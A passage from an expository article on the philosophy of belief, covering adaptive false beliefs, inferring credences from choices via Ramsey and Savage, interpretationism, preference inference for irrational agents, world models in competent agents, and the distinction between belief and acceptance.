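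In their reply, McKay and Dennett said that none of Johnson's points about these experiments helped his case. They were more impressed by an unpublished finding, reported in another commentary, that religious words make people more conscious of how they appear to others. They left open the possibility that religious beliefs are useful misbeliefs, perhaps produced by cultural rather than genetic evolution. They concluded that researchers would have to assess the mechanisms and their evolutionary disadvantages before anyone could say whether it is generally easier for a mind to misinform itself than to stay accurate and adjust its policies.

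### When a false belief would be the better design

McKay and Efferson argue that the stronger claim depends on an assumption that some constraint has kept selection from producing Bayesian beliefs. Without such a constraint, and other things being equal, an agent cannot do better than have the beliefs of a Bayesian, because it can take into account how harmful each possible error would be when it decides what to do. Systematically biased beliefs would then not be adaptive. They complain that Haselton and Nettle never mention this assumption.

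Haselton and Nettle illustrate this view with experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff, in which loudspeakers on cables moved towards or away from listeners. Rising loudness usually means that something is approaching, and listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle's explanation is that it is better to be ready for an approaching object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and decide separately how early to get ready.

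Suppose a rock will arrive in four seconds and the listener should start moving in two. She can judge the arrival time correctly and leave a margin of two seconds, or believe the rock will arrive in three seconds and leave a margin of one. Either way, she moves at the right moment. Now suppose something prevents accurate estimates, so that hers must be either too early or too late on average. It is then usually better for them to be too early. This is McKay and Efferson's case for biased belief, and it shows only which direction of error is better when error is unavoidable.

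Even this conclusion holds only if she is limited in how well she can adjust her actions. If she always thought that the rock would arrive a second later than it did, she could compensate with a margin of three seconds. A bias towards early estimates has an advantage only if selection can change the estimate more easily than the margin. McKay and Dennett similarly state that selection favours a signal that misleads an animal only if the animal cannot correct for the signal, or if misleading it takes fewer resources or is more robust than giving it a policy suited to the truth.

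McKay and Efferson consider two possible constraints. The first is that the mind uses the same general-purpose machinery for many tasks, so improving one kind of judgement might make another worse. But evolutionary psychologists, who developed error management theory, tend to think that the mind consists of many specialised systems, which selection could improve separately unless they interacted. The second is that the brain circuits needed for Bayesian reasoning in every domain would require too many resources. McKay and Efferson leave it to others to judge whether either constraint exists.

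Johnson, Haselton and colleagues give several more reasons why biased beliefs might evolve. They accept that cautious policies would work well for an agent who could accurately estimate how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. But people often cannot keep track of these things, and working out the best decision from many variables takes effort and introduces further mistakes. A built-in bias could replace the calculation. It might also take fewer of the body's resources to produce or run, give faster responses, or evolve more readily from existing machinery. Finally, selection might be unable to reach a better design because the intermediate steps would all be worse than what the population already had.

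Most of these limits could favour a crude policy as easily as a false belief. An animal can jump at anything long and thin quickly and with little calculation, without overestimating the number of snakes. The last two limits support the theory better. If an animal's ancestors already acted on whatever seemed most likely, a small change that made snakes seem likelier could have protected them, while a new way of weighing how bad each mistake would be might have required many changes at once. That would be a good reason to expect selection to bias belief, but someone would have to show that the animal's ancestors worked this way.

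Johnson and colleagues also quote Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's verdict that man "is not Bayesian at all". If that is right, constraints of some kind do exist, but the resulting errors need not lean towards caution where caution has little downside. People can also reason badly in ways unrelated to the consequences of error.

Some mathematical models include biased estimates. Johnson and colleagues describe a 1992 model by Bouskila and Blumstein in which animals cannot assess the risk of predators perfectly. Animals that overestimate the risk die less often than those that underestimate it or have no bias, and over a certain range the overestimate reduces their fitness only slightly. In a 2011 model by Johnson and James Fowler, overconfidence can persist in a population when contestants are unsure of their opponents and could gain enough compared with what they could lose. Overconfidence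 is the opposite of the error that Dennett recommended for his beast, and which error is better depends on the possible gains and losses. In both models, an animal with accurate estimates could make the same choices if it were suitably cautious or bold. The models therefore support a bias in belief only if such animals were not among the variants that selection could act on.

McKay and Dennett also object that a useful falsehood may not stay useful. They imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to give its owner extra time. Once she realises this, she allows for the ten minutes and gains nothing. Brains adjust similarly. People who wear lenses that invert what they see blunder about at first but act almost normally after a few days. An internal warning that is usually false should therefore lose its effect, unless the system that receives it cannot remember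 how reliable it has been or cannot learn to discount it.

Some sensory systems may be isolated enough for that. But McKay and Dennett are looking for lasting false beliefs that matter to the whole organism, and a signal too isolated to be corrected may also be too isolated to count as a belief in that sense. A belief that the animal can use for many purposes is easier to correct and, like the smoke alarm's doubled reading, can spoil other decisions. Defenders of biased belief therefore need cases between these extremes. An exaggerated belief in one's own strength or attractiveness may be such a case, since it has many uses and is hard to check.

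### Whether selection favours true beliefs at all

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of the question. W. V. Quine thought that creatures whose expectations were usually wrong would tend to die before they could reproduce. Stich used his omnivore example to argue that an animal with more false beliefs may be more likely to survive. In *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, Nanay (2023) calls Stich's argument the "better safe than sorry" argument, a name he takes from a 2001 paper by Stephens.

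Nanay gives the example of two mice. One has a cat detector that goes off whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The other's detector goes off only for something that smells like a cat and has visible whiskers. Suppose something approaches each mouse a hundred times, and two of these are cats, one of which has no whiskers. The first mouse runs away a hundred times and is right twice. The second runs away once and is right, but the cat without whiskers then eats it.

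Which mouse is more reliable depends on the measure, and Nanay borrows two from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Cartesian reliability is the probability that a claim is true if the agent believes it, and Jamesian reliability is the probability that the agent believes it if it is true. The first mouse scores 2 per cent on the Cartesian measure and 100 per cent on the Jamesian one, while the second scores 100 per cent and 50 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, and the best balance depends on the environment. Where running away burns a lot of energy and food is scarce, the nervous mouse may starve. Nanay concludes that selection does not favour reliability of either kind in all circumstances.

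Dennett answered in 1987 that circumstances that reward false beliefs are rare. Nanay doubts this, because a mistake can do little harm in many environments. McKay and Dennett add a point from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who remarks that saying natural selection does not care about truth is like saying it does not care about digesting food. Animals sometimes benefit from vomiting, but stomachs still evolved mainly to digest. McKay and Dennett think that misbelief, too, can be useful only to an animal whose beliefs are largely true. The nervous mouse's false alarms would not save it if it were also wrong about where its hole was.

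The mouse example also depends on the assumption that the detector represents a cat. If the first mouse's detector represents only that something may be approaching, it is right far more often, and the mouse runs away on exactly the same occasions. The argument shows that selection can favour frequent false alarms, but showing that it favours false beliefs would require a separate reason to think the alarm means "cat".

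Nanay makes an exception for what he calls pragmatic representations, which directly guide an action. An animal reaching for an apple has to represent where the apple is, how large it is and how heavy it is. A mouse can survive running from many harmless shadows, but an animal that misjudges the position of its food will keep missing it. He argues that selection does favour reliable mechanisms for producing these representations. Neuhoff's results seem hard to reconcile with this claim, because listeners judged an approaching object to be closer than it was, even though a person needs to know its distance to get out of its way.

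## The view that a wide enough pattern of choices fixes what an agent believes

Some philosophers think that an observer who knew enough about a person's choices could work out what she believes, because her estimate of a danger affects many things. A smoke alarm that doubles its readings can go off at the same moments as an accurate one, and the difference shows only if the reading also controls something else, such as a fan. But a pedestrian's estimate of how likely a car is to come affects whether she looks, whether she calls her dog back from the kerb, which bets she will take and how surprised she is when a car appears. Other philosophers go further and deny that there would be anything more to find out about what she believes.

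### Finding where the choice changes

The method goes back to "Truth and Probability", a 1926 essay by the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, quotes his rough account of a degree of belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Ramsey imagines reaching a crossroads, taking the road he thinks is right, and then seeing someone across the fields who could give him directions. Whether he goes over to ask depends on how far it is, how much he would mind being on the wrong road, and how confident he is of the way. The distance he is prepared to walk can therefore measure his confidence.

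Suppose a traveller would lose 60 minutes by taking the wrong road, and would make a detour of at most 15 minutes to ask for directions. At that limit, a certain loss of 15 minutes is as bad as the risk of losing 60. He must therefore put the chance that he is wrong at 15/60, so his credence that he is right is 0.75. An observer who had only seen him make a five-minute detour would have learned only that he put the chance of being wrong at 5/60 or higher.

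An observer can use precautions in the same way, by keeping the danger fixed and changing how bad the errors are. Suppose a courier decides each morning whether to wrap her parcels against rain. On the first morning, a soaked parcel would be 19 times as bad as a needless wrapping, so her decision threshold is 0.05, and she wraps them. On the second, it would be four times as bad, so the threshold is 0.2, and she wraps them again. On the third, the two errors are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5, and she leaves them unwrapped. If the forecast is the same each day and she follows the rule, her credence in rain lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A fourth morning, with soaking twice as bad as needless wrapping, would show whether it is above or below one third.

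The pattern can also show that no steady credence explains her choices. A courier who wraps parcels purely from habit will still wrap them when the threshold is 0.99. One who wraps them at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.05 fits no single credence. Either the observer has misjudged what she cares about, or her credence changed from one morning to the next, or she decides in some other way.

### Separating what she believes from what she wants

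The observer can infer the courier's credence from her choices only if he knows how much she minds wet parcels. Otherwise he cannot separate her credence from her caution, just as the neighbour could not tell Ada's beliefs about frost from Ben's.

Ramsey's solution is to measure value first. As *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* explains, he begins with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not matter to the agent. She must also think it as likely to be true as false. The proposition that a coin will land heads may do. If she would rather have a concert ticket than nothing, but does not care whether she wins it on heads or on tails, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

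The coin then provides a scale, on which the ticket has a value of 1 and getting nothing has a value of 0. If she is indifferent between a meal and a coin toss for the ticket, the meal is worth 0.5 to her. If she is indifferent between a coffee and a coin toss for the meal, the coffee is worth 0.25. If she is also indifferent between getting the coffee for certain and getting the ticket only if a car passes in the next minute, her credence that a car will pass is 0.25. In the 1950s the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues tried Ramsey's method on students, using a die with nonsense syllables on its faces so that nobody would favour one result. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott has since proposed a version that does not need neutral propositions.

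In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage found another way to cancel out value, by comparing two bets with the same prize. Suppose a pedestrian is offered either £10 if a car passes or £10 if the top card of a shuffled pack is a heart. If she prefers the bet on the car, she must think the chance of one passing is greater than one in four. How much she values £10 makes no difference, provided she would rather have it than not. By replacing the heart with other chance events, an observer can narrow down her credence as far as he likes.

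Savage proved a general result of this kind, now known as a representation theorem. In the summary by Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, such a theorem states that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one probability function and one utility function reproduce them as the choices of someone maximising expected utility. (The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.) Savage's conditions are demanding:

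- The agent can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that nobody could ever offer her, and her ranking is complete and transitive.
- Her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it whichever state obtains.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
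- She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- She can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part never reverses a strict preference. This requires infinitely many states.

The theorem needs one further axiom when there are infinitely many outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Decision Theory*). No real observer could check whether a person meets all these conditions. The theorem matters because it describes an ideal case in which choices alone determine both a set of probabilities and a set of values.

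### Belief as the best interpretation

Ramsey and Savage offer ways to calculate a credence. For interpretationists, the best overall interpretation of an agent's behaviour also settles what it believes.

Davidson asks how someone could understand a speaker whose language she does not know. She can observe which sentences he holds true and in what circumstances, but whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, by which she should assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. In later work, Davidson combined this principle with Ramsey's method, so that she could also use the speaker's preferences to help work out his beliefs, values and meanings together.

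In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher David Lewis supposes that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. This information includes facts about the inside of Karl's head, so Lewis claims less for behaviour alone than his place among interpretationists might suggest. The right answer is the one that best satisfies several principles, including that Karl should mostly do what his beliefs and desires give him reason to do, and that he should mostly believe what his evidence supports. Lewis also warned that any action fits some perverse combination of belief and desire. For example, a man might look before crossing because he wants to please the moon and thinks that looking will do so, and only the principle about evidence rules out that explanation.

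According to Dennett, an agent really has certain beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given where it has been and what it could notice, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then expects it to act accordingly. Dennett also holds that if two interpretations predicted everything equally well, no deeper fact would make one of them correct. This is easy to accept if they differ only over whether a pedestrian's credence that a car is coming is 0.20 or 0.21, but harder if they disagree about whether she thinks one is coming.

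Dennett's view is consistent with the objection he and McKay raised about the road. A pedestrian might look, bet that nothing is coming, and jump when a lorry appears. This behaviour makes good sense if she thinks the road is probably empty and badly wants not to be hit. An observer who interpreted her as believing that a car is coming would need separate explanations for the bet and the jump.

The best argument for interpretationism is that it is hard to say what a belief could involve beyond such a pattern. Suppose someone insisted that the pedestrian believed a car was coming, although this belief did not affect her choices, remarks, feelings or inferences, and would not in any other circumstances. It would be unclear why her inner state counted as a belief about a car, or as a belief at all.

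Dispositional accounts reach a similar position without requiring a single best interpretation. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having most of the dispositions people stereotypically associate with that belief. These include dispositions to act, to reason in certain ways and to have feelings such as surprise. In one example, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet she is surprised when a black student makes an intelligent remark. He thinks she neither clearly believes what she says nor clearly fails to believe it. The pedestrian is a simpler case, because people who believe a road is empty often look anyway. Schwitzgebel does not reduce belief to outward behaviour, because feelings and private thoughts are partly hidden from observers.

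### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

Savage's comparison of bets cancels out the value of the prize only if the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs. The woman whose house the sea may destroy puts the chance of losing it next winter at 10 per cent. Losing it would leave her so poor that every sum of money would be worth three times as much to her. An observer offers her a choice between £100 if the sea destroys the house and £100 if he draws a heart.

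Let £100 be worth 1 unit to her if the house survives and 3 if it does not. The bet on the sea has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The bet on the heart pays out a quarter of the time, whatever happens to the house, so its expected value is 0.25 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), which is also 0.3. She is therefore indifferent between the bets, and an observer following Savage would conclude that she puts the chance of losing her house at 25 per cent.

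She meets Savage's conditions, which require her to prefer £100 to nothing in both states, but not equally strongly. The theorem still produces a unique probability for her, but it is the wrong one, because choices of this kind fix only the product of how likely she thinks a state is and how much outcomes matter to her in it. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose values depend on the state, as ours arguably do.

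One reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail, treating "£100 and no house" and "£100 and a house" as different prizes. But Savage requires her to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including an impossible bet that gives her "£100 and no house" if the house survives. Ramsey's coin works better because, if she can say how she would feel about a toss in which heads meant losing the house and gaining £100, the observer can measure that outcome's value separately. He still has to rely on what she says about an offer he cannot make.

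In practice, he can also change the prize. If she cares about a donkey sanctuary and would value a donation to it equally whether or not she lost her home, he can work out her true credence from a bet that pays the sanctuary. But to choose such a prize, he must already know something about her values that he has not learned from her choices between bets. The pedestrian's bet on passing cars is less of a problem, because ten pounds is worth much the same to her whether or not a car goes by while she stands on the pavement.

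### Different accounts of the same preferences

Someone can meet all Savage's conditions, and value each prize the same in every state, without having the probabilities that the theorem assigns to her. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that other functions reproduce the same choices. Let *p* be the probability that the theorem assigns to a claim, and let *b* = 9*p* + 1, so *b* runs from 1 to 10. Someone who weighted each outcome's value by *b* − 1 would rank all her options just as an expected utility maximiser does.

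This alternative resembles a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A person with a *b* of 3.25 is exactly as ready to bet as one with a *p* of 0.25, and both functions rank claims in the same order. Other substitutes can reverse that order. Let *d* = 1 − *p*, and suppose that she weights each outcome by 1 − *d*. Her choices are the same, but anyone who took *d* for her degree of belief would think her most confident of the claims she is readiest to bet against. An interpretationist can reply that *d* measures doubt, because a state that makes people bet against a claim, deny it and feel surprised when it proves true is simply doubt.

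Meacham and Weisberg take the worry further, remarking that one could represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it would still be a machine. They then imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and thinks a certain plan will do so, yet he prefers a plan that will keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the representation theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise writes that these theorems give no indication that a probability function built from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief.

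Interpretationists will doubt that the story about Holmes is possible. If he still protects Adler, still says that he wants her safe and still worries about her, it is unclear in what sense he has Moriarty's desires. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and answer that it relies on an extra assumption connecting belief and desire to preference, which the theorem does not supply. They argue that the evidence does not justify this assumption if it is empirical, and that the resulting account of belief is uninteresting if it is not.

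Part of their evidence is that people act against their own interests from impulse or temptation. They add that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. An observer might infer from this choice that they believe cockroaches are dangerous. But the observer could also notice that the same people would bet heavily against being hurt and would be embarrassed if asked what they were afraid of. The case is therefore a serious problem for anyone who defines belief through preference alone, and a milder one for Lewis or Schwitzgebel, who take emotions and reasoning into account.

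The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that the probabilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's real beliefs, but it defends treating them as such by inference to the best explanation. If someone's choices fit together as though she had certain credences, the most likely explanation is that she has them. The attribution is then a hypothesis that further evidence could overturn. This is a weaker conclusion than interpretationists want, but it may be all an observer needs.

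Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk so calm that he is indifferent between all outcomes, although he still has opinions about how likely they are. Every bet is the same to him, so his choices give an observer no pattern to interpret. Elliott, who notes that critics often dismiss Ramsey's approach out of hand as behaviouristic, also discusses the monk. A supporter of the approach could say that the monk has a credence of 0.2 in rain if his state would lead him to bet accordingly should he come to want something. This reply makes belief depend on choices the monk might make, which someone watching him cannot observe.

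### Stakes that alter the belief

Bracketing a credence also assumes that it stays the same when the stakes change. DeRose's husband outside the bank says that his stayed the same, but a courier with a valuable load may study the sky more carefully and change her mind about the rain. An offer can itself be evidence, since a stranger who promises a pedestrian £10,000 if a car passes in the next minute presumably has some reason to think that none will.

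Sometimes a bet affects the outcome it is about. A woman may be fairly sure that she will be asleep by midnight, but doubt that she would be if she had bet £10,000 on it, so she turns down a bet at odds that match her credence. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that in such cases we cannot equate credences with betting rates, because how likely the agent thinks something is differs from how likely she thinks it would be if she bet on it.

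An observer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the prize small and fixed. For every whole number *x* from 1 to 99, he asks the pedestrian whether she would rather have £10 if a car passes or an *x* per cent chance of £10. He then picks one of the questions at random and gives her what she chose. If she prefers the bet on the car up to 20 per cent and the lottery from 21 per cent onwards, her credence lies between 0.20 and 0.21. She has no reason to misstate her preferences, since each answer matters only if he picks that question.

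The woman who bets on falling asleep may lie awake for less time if she can win only £10, but the method cannot remove interference altogether. It also measures what the pedestrian thinks while she is calm, so if standing at the edge of a fast road makes cars seem more likely to her, her answers on the pavement will not show it. Outright belief may also change with the situation, even if credence is stable. Some philosophers hold that a person can stop believing that a road is empty just because a mistake would now be more serious.

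### When the observer must also infer the agent's mistakes

Ramsey and Savage assume that the agent chooses well, given her own beliefs and desires. Real people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can never work this out from behaviour alone.

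Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation, so the planner contains all the agent's good sense, biases and blunders. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and of how the environment works, so the observer would learn nothing by watching for longer.

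The basic theorem holds that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. So a pedestrian who looks for traffic at every kerb could have any reward function.

Scientists normally reject such contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. In the pedestrian's case, the first is that she wants nothing and is built to behave as she does. The second is that she finds each action she performs rewarding for its own sake and always takes the most rewarding action available.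 The third is that she dislikes everything she does and always chooses what she likes least.

The same reversal works on sensible explanations. A woman who wants to stay alive and plans fairly well would do exactly the same things as a woman who wants to be run over and plans correspondingly badly, so no observation can favour either description. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.

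These results assume deterministic policies and a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several values, take little code. In a language designed to favour the sensible explanation, that explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their argument is that any realistic account of human bias has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

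The theorem is about rewards and planners, and in its framework a false belief is one more reason why someone plans badly. But its one-line proof also works for beliefs. For any policy and any set of beliefs, there is a decision rule that ignores the beliefs and produces the policy. So no pattern of choices, however wide, fixes what an agent believes unless the observer assumes something about how the agent's beliefs lead it to act.

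Interpretationists have always made such an assumption, which is why Davidson and Lewis need a principle of charity as well as evidence from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people understand one another, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Weaker assumptions may be enough for some purposes. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, have inferred both people's preferences and particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead.

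An interpretationist should worry more that the supposedly shared assumptions may not be universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the best interpretation of a cautious person depends on who is interpreting her, either some interpreters are wrong for a reason that her behaviour does not reveal, or her beliefs are partly relative to an interpreter.

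### Recovering a model of the world from a competent agent

It is easier to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices if the observer knows what the agent is trying to do and how often it succeeds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can extract this knowledge from its choices.

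The extraction resembles Savage's comparison of bets. Suppose a robot will pull a stiff lever ten times, and the observer lets it choose whether to aim for the lever sticking at most three times or more than three times. The robot presses a button to show its choice. A competent robot will choose the likelier result, and the observer can repeat the question with other numbers to find where the choice flips. If the robot chooses "more than two" over "at most two" and "at most three" over "more than three", the lever must stick on between about 26 and 35 per cent of pulls. Longer series of pulls give narrower ranges.

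Both kinds of failure are equally bad for the robot, as they were for the pedestrian who had to stake her life on whether a car was coming, so caution doesn't affect the robot's answer. The observer also doesn't have to guess what the robot wants, because he sets its goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability of each result depends only on the current state and action and never changes over time. The agent's policy is deterministic. It must also be competent, in that for every goal made up of at most *n* successive steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Here δ is a maximum failure rate. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the observer's estimate of *P* is wrong by at most

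√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate of 10 per cent, an estimate of a probability of one half is wrong by at most about 0.075. For a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may do well without having learned about rare events. Its choices can then barely constrain its estimate of an unlikely danger, and unlikely dangers are the usual reason for precautions such as looking before crossing.

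An agent need not meet these conditions perfectly. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But a second theorem shows that no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at achieving things in the next step.

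How much this reveals about belief depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's real probabilities with limited error, which is stricter than some older uses. They criticise a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, often cited as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a policy of doing the same thing in every state. By that standard, a pedestrian who looks at every kerb out of habit has a model of the traffic.

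Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent uses its model to plan, or about what it knows in any deeper sense. Their proof assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that do not. More importantly for the question of belief, the procedure recovers facts about the environment. The theorem would not cover a robot that wrongly thought the lever hardly ever stuck, because that robot would choose the wrong goals and fail too often.

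They can turn the result into one about belief by redefining competence. They assume that the robot chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than that it succeeds nearly as often as possible in reality. The same procedure then recovers that model, true or false, with the same accuracy. This requires less of the agent than Savage does, because it needs no complete ranking of acts and allows for imperfect planning. But it assumes that the agent has a model and follows it closely, which an observer does not know about someone who may be acting from habit.

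## The view that acting as if something is true is not believing it

Someone who acts from habit may have no opinion about the danger she guards against. Another person may have a definite opinion but deliberately reason from a different one. For example, a lawyer who privately thinks his client is guilty may treat him as innocent until the trial is over. Some philosophers call the lawyer's attitude acceptance and argue that it differs from belief, even when the two lead to the same behaviour.

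### Taking something for granted in one decision

Bratman came to the distinction through his work on planning. People have limited time, so they treat some matters as settled in order to decide others. He argues that they do not always believe what they treat as settled. Belief aims at truth and depends on evidence. People cannot normally choose what to believe, and their beliefs do not change from one decision to the next. But a person can choose to accept a claim for a practical reason, and for one decision only.

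In Bratman's building example, a man must decide whether he can afford the whole project at once or should split it in two. Suppose five contractors each estimate between £8,000 and £12,000, and he thinks each will most likely charge £10,000. He takes it for granted that all five will charge the maximum, so he budgets for £60,000. If he has only £55,000, he splits the project, although he would bet on a total of about £50,000. Overestimating the total delays some of the work, while underestimating it could leave him with an unfinished building and no money.

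Bratman also describes a driver on a narrow, winding road who assumes at every blind turn that a car is coming, although she thinks this unlikely. She might slow down and keep to her own side, just as she would if she believed it. Acceptance fits the driver better than it fits the pedestrian, who would wait on the kerb if she took it for granted that a car was coming.

People can accept claims for reasons unrelated to caution. Paglieri quotes two of Bratman's other examples in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*. In the first, a man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime. When the man plans a dinner party, he assumes out of loyalty that his friend is innocent, but he would not assume this if he were on the jury. In the second, a soldier who doubts he will survive the day plans his tour of the battlefield as if he will, because he could not plan at all otherwise. Bratman adds that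 people also accept claims to simplify their reasoning and to cooperate with others.

Paglieri doubts that these cases require a state of mind separate from belief. In his view, the builder believes that costs could reach the maximum, wants to avoid bankruptcy, and acts accordingly. The loyal friend can have the same doubts at the dinner table and on the jury but act differently because his aims differ. Paglieri also finds it odd to say that the builder accepts that costs will reach the maximum, when the builder is only refusing to take the risk.

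This explanation fits the driver well but leaves out part of how the builder reasons. Suppose he thinks each contractor has a one in five chance of charging the maximum, independently of the others. The chance that all five will do so is then 1 in 3,125. Someone who weighed each possible total by its likelihood would probably set aside less than £60,000, unless running short would be ruinous. The builder instead calculates from a fixed figure. Paglieri could reply that the builder also wants to save effort. On either account, the builder does not believe that the total will be £60,000, so an observer should not infer that belief from his budget.

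### A feeling and a policy

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. For Cohen, belief is a passive disposition to feel that the claim is true when considering the question, while acceptance is an active policy of using the claim as a premise.

A person who accepts several claims is committed to what she can see follows from them, but Cohen thinks belief does not work this way. The builder who accepts the maximum charge for each of the five contractors has to accept a total of £60,000. He may also believe of each contractor individually that they will charge less than the maximum. But he need not believe that all five will, since he puts the chance of that at only about one in three.

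Cohen gives the example of a lawyer who defends a client he thinks is guilty. In another of his examples, as Lynch retells it, a judge believes that a defendant is guilty but finds him not guilty because the evidence falls short of the legal standard. Lynch adds that if the charge was fraud, the judge would probably not invest in the man's next scheme. Someone who inferred the judge's belief from the verdict alone would be wrong, and how she invests her own money would be better evidence of it. Cohen also asks whether statements in general express what people believe or what they accept. If they often express acceptance, even a sincere statement is weaker evidence of belief than it seems.

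Bratman and Cohen both treat the consequences of an error as a reason for accepting something, not for believing it. Lynch defends this with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which the CIA suspects one of its employees, Gordon, of being a double agent. Mele says that because Gordon's colleagues would be in danger if they wrongly trusted him, they need less evidence to believe that he is guilty than to believe that he is innocent. Lynch replies that nobody could reason, "The evidence suggests that he is innocent, but trusting him by mistake would be disastrous, so he is guilty," although it would make sense to conclude, "so I'll treat him as guilty."

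Ema Sullivan-Bissett suggests that the danger changes how much evidence the colleagues require, rather than giving them a reason to believe anything. Lynch compares this with a teacher who marks essays on merit but sets the pass mark for practical reasons. If she marked the essays first and chose the pass mark afterwards, the practical reasons would be among her reasons for failing a student. Similarly, if the colleagues had already collected their evidence, thinking about the danger would finally make them believe that Gordon was guilty. Lynch finds this as implausible as the original reasoning.

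Lynch admits that he cannot rule out that expecting a serious error changes how much evidence people require without their treating it as a reason. The biases described by error management theory could arise in this way. His argument is therefore more convincing about people who consciously weigh the risks than about biases produced by evolution.

### Positive illusions as policies

In a 2009 commentary, Keith Frankish applies the distinction to positive illusions, the one kind of false belief that McKay and Dennett thought selection had probably favoured. He asks whether people believe their flattering views of themselves or have merely adopted them because they are comforting or useful. He points out that people often try to think positively because others advise it, and do not feel they are breaking any rule about evidence. Frankish concedes that this is not decisive, since people may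 control their beliefs only indirectly and may be deceiving themselves.

He proposes to look at how people judge themselves when they care only about the truth. Researchers would ask participants to rate their own abilities and offer different rewards for accuracy. The researchers would not need a way to check the ratings, as long as the participants thought they had one. If someone gave herself a lower rating when the reward was larger, that would suggest she had accepted the more flattering rating without believing it.

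A larger reward might also make her think harder and change her mind. The researchers could check this by reducing the reward again. She should return to the flattering rating if she had accepted it because it was comforting, but keep the lower one if she had changed her mind. A rating that never changed would be harder to interpret. Frankish points out that the more strongly someone is motivated to accept a claim, the harder it is to create a situation in which she cares more about the truth.

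McKay and Dennett replied that his experiment was well worth pursuing. They jokingly suggested the name "c-lief" for acceptance, which they took to be more sophisticated than belief and unique to humans. Frankish similarly argues that accepting something for practical reasons requires being able to recognise when a decision should depend only on the truth. If they are right, acceptance cannot explain why the omnivore avoids food, but a simple policy of caution still can.

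### Accepting a hypothesis in science

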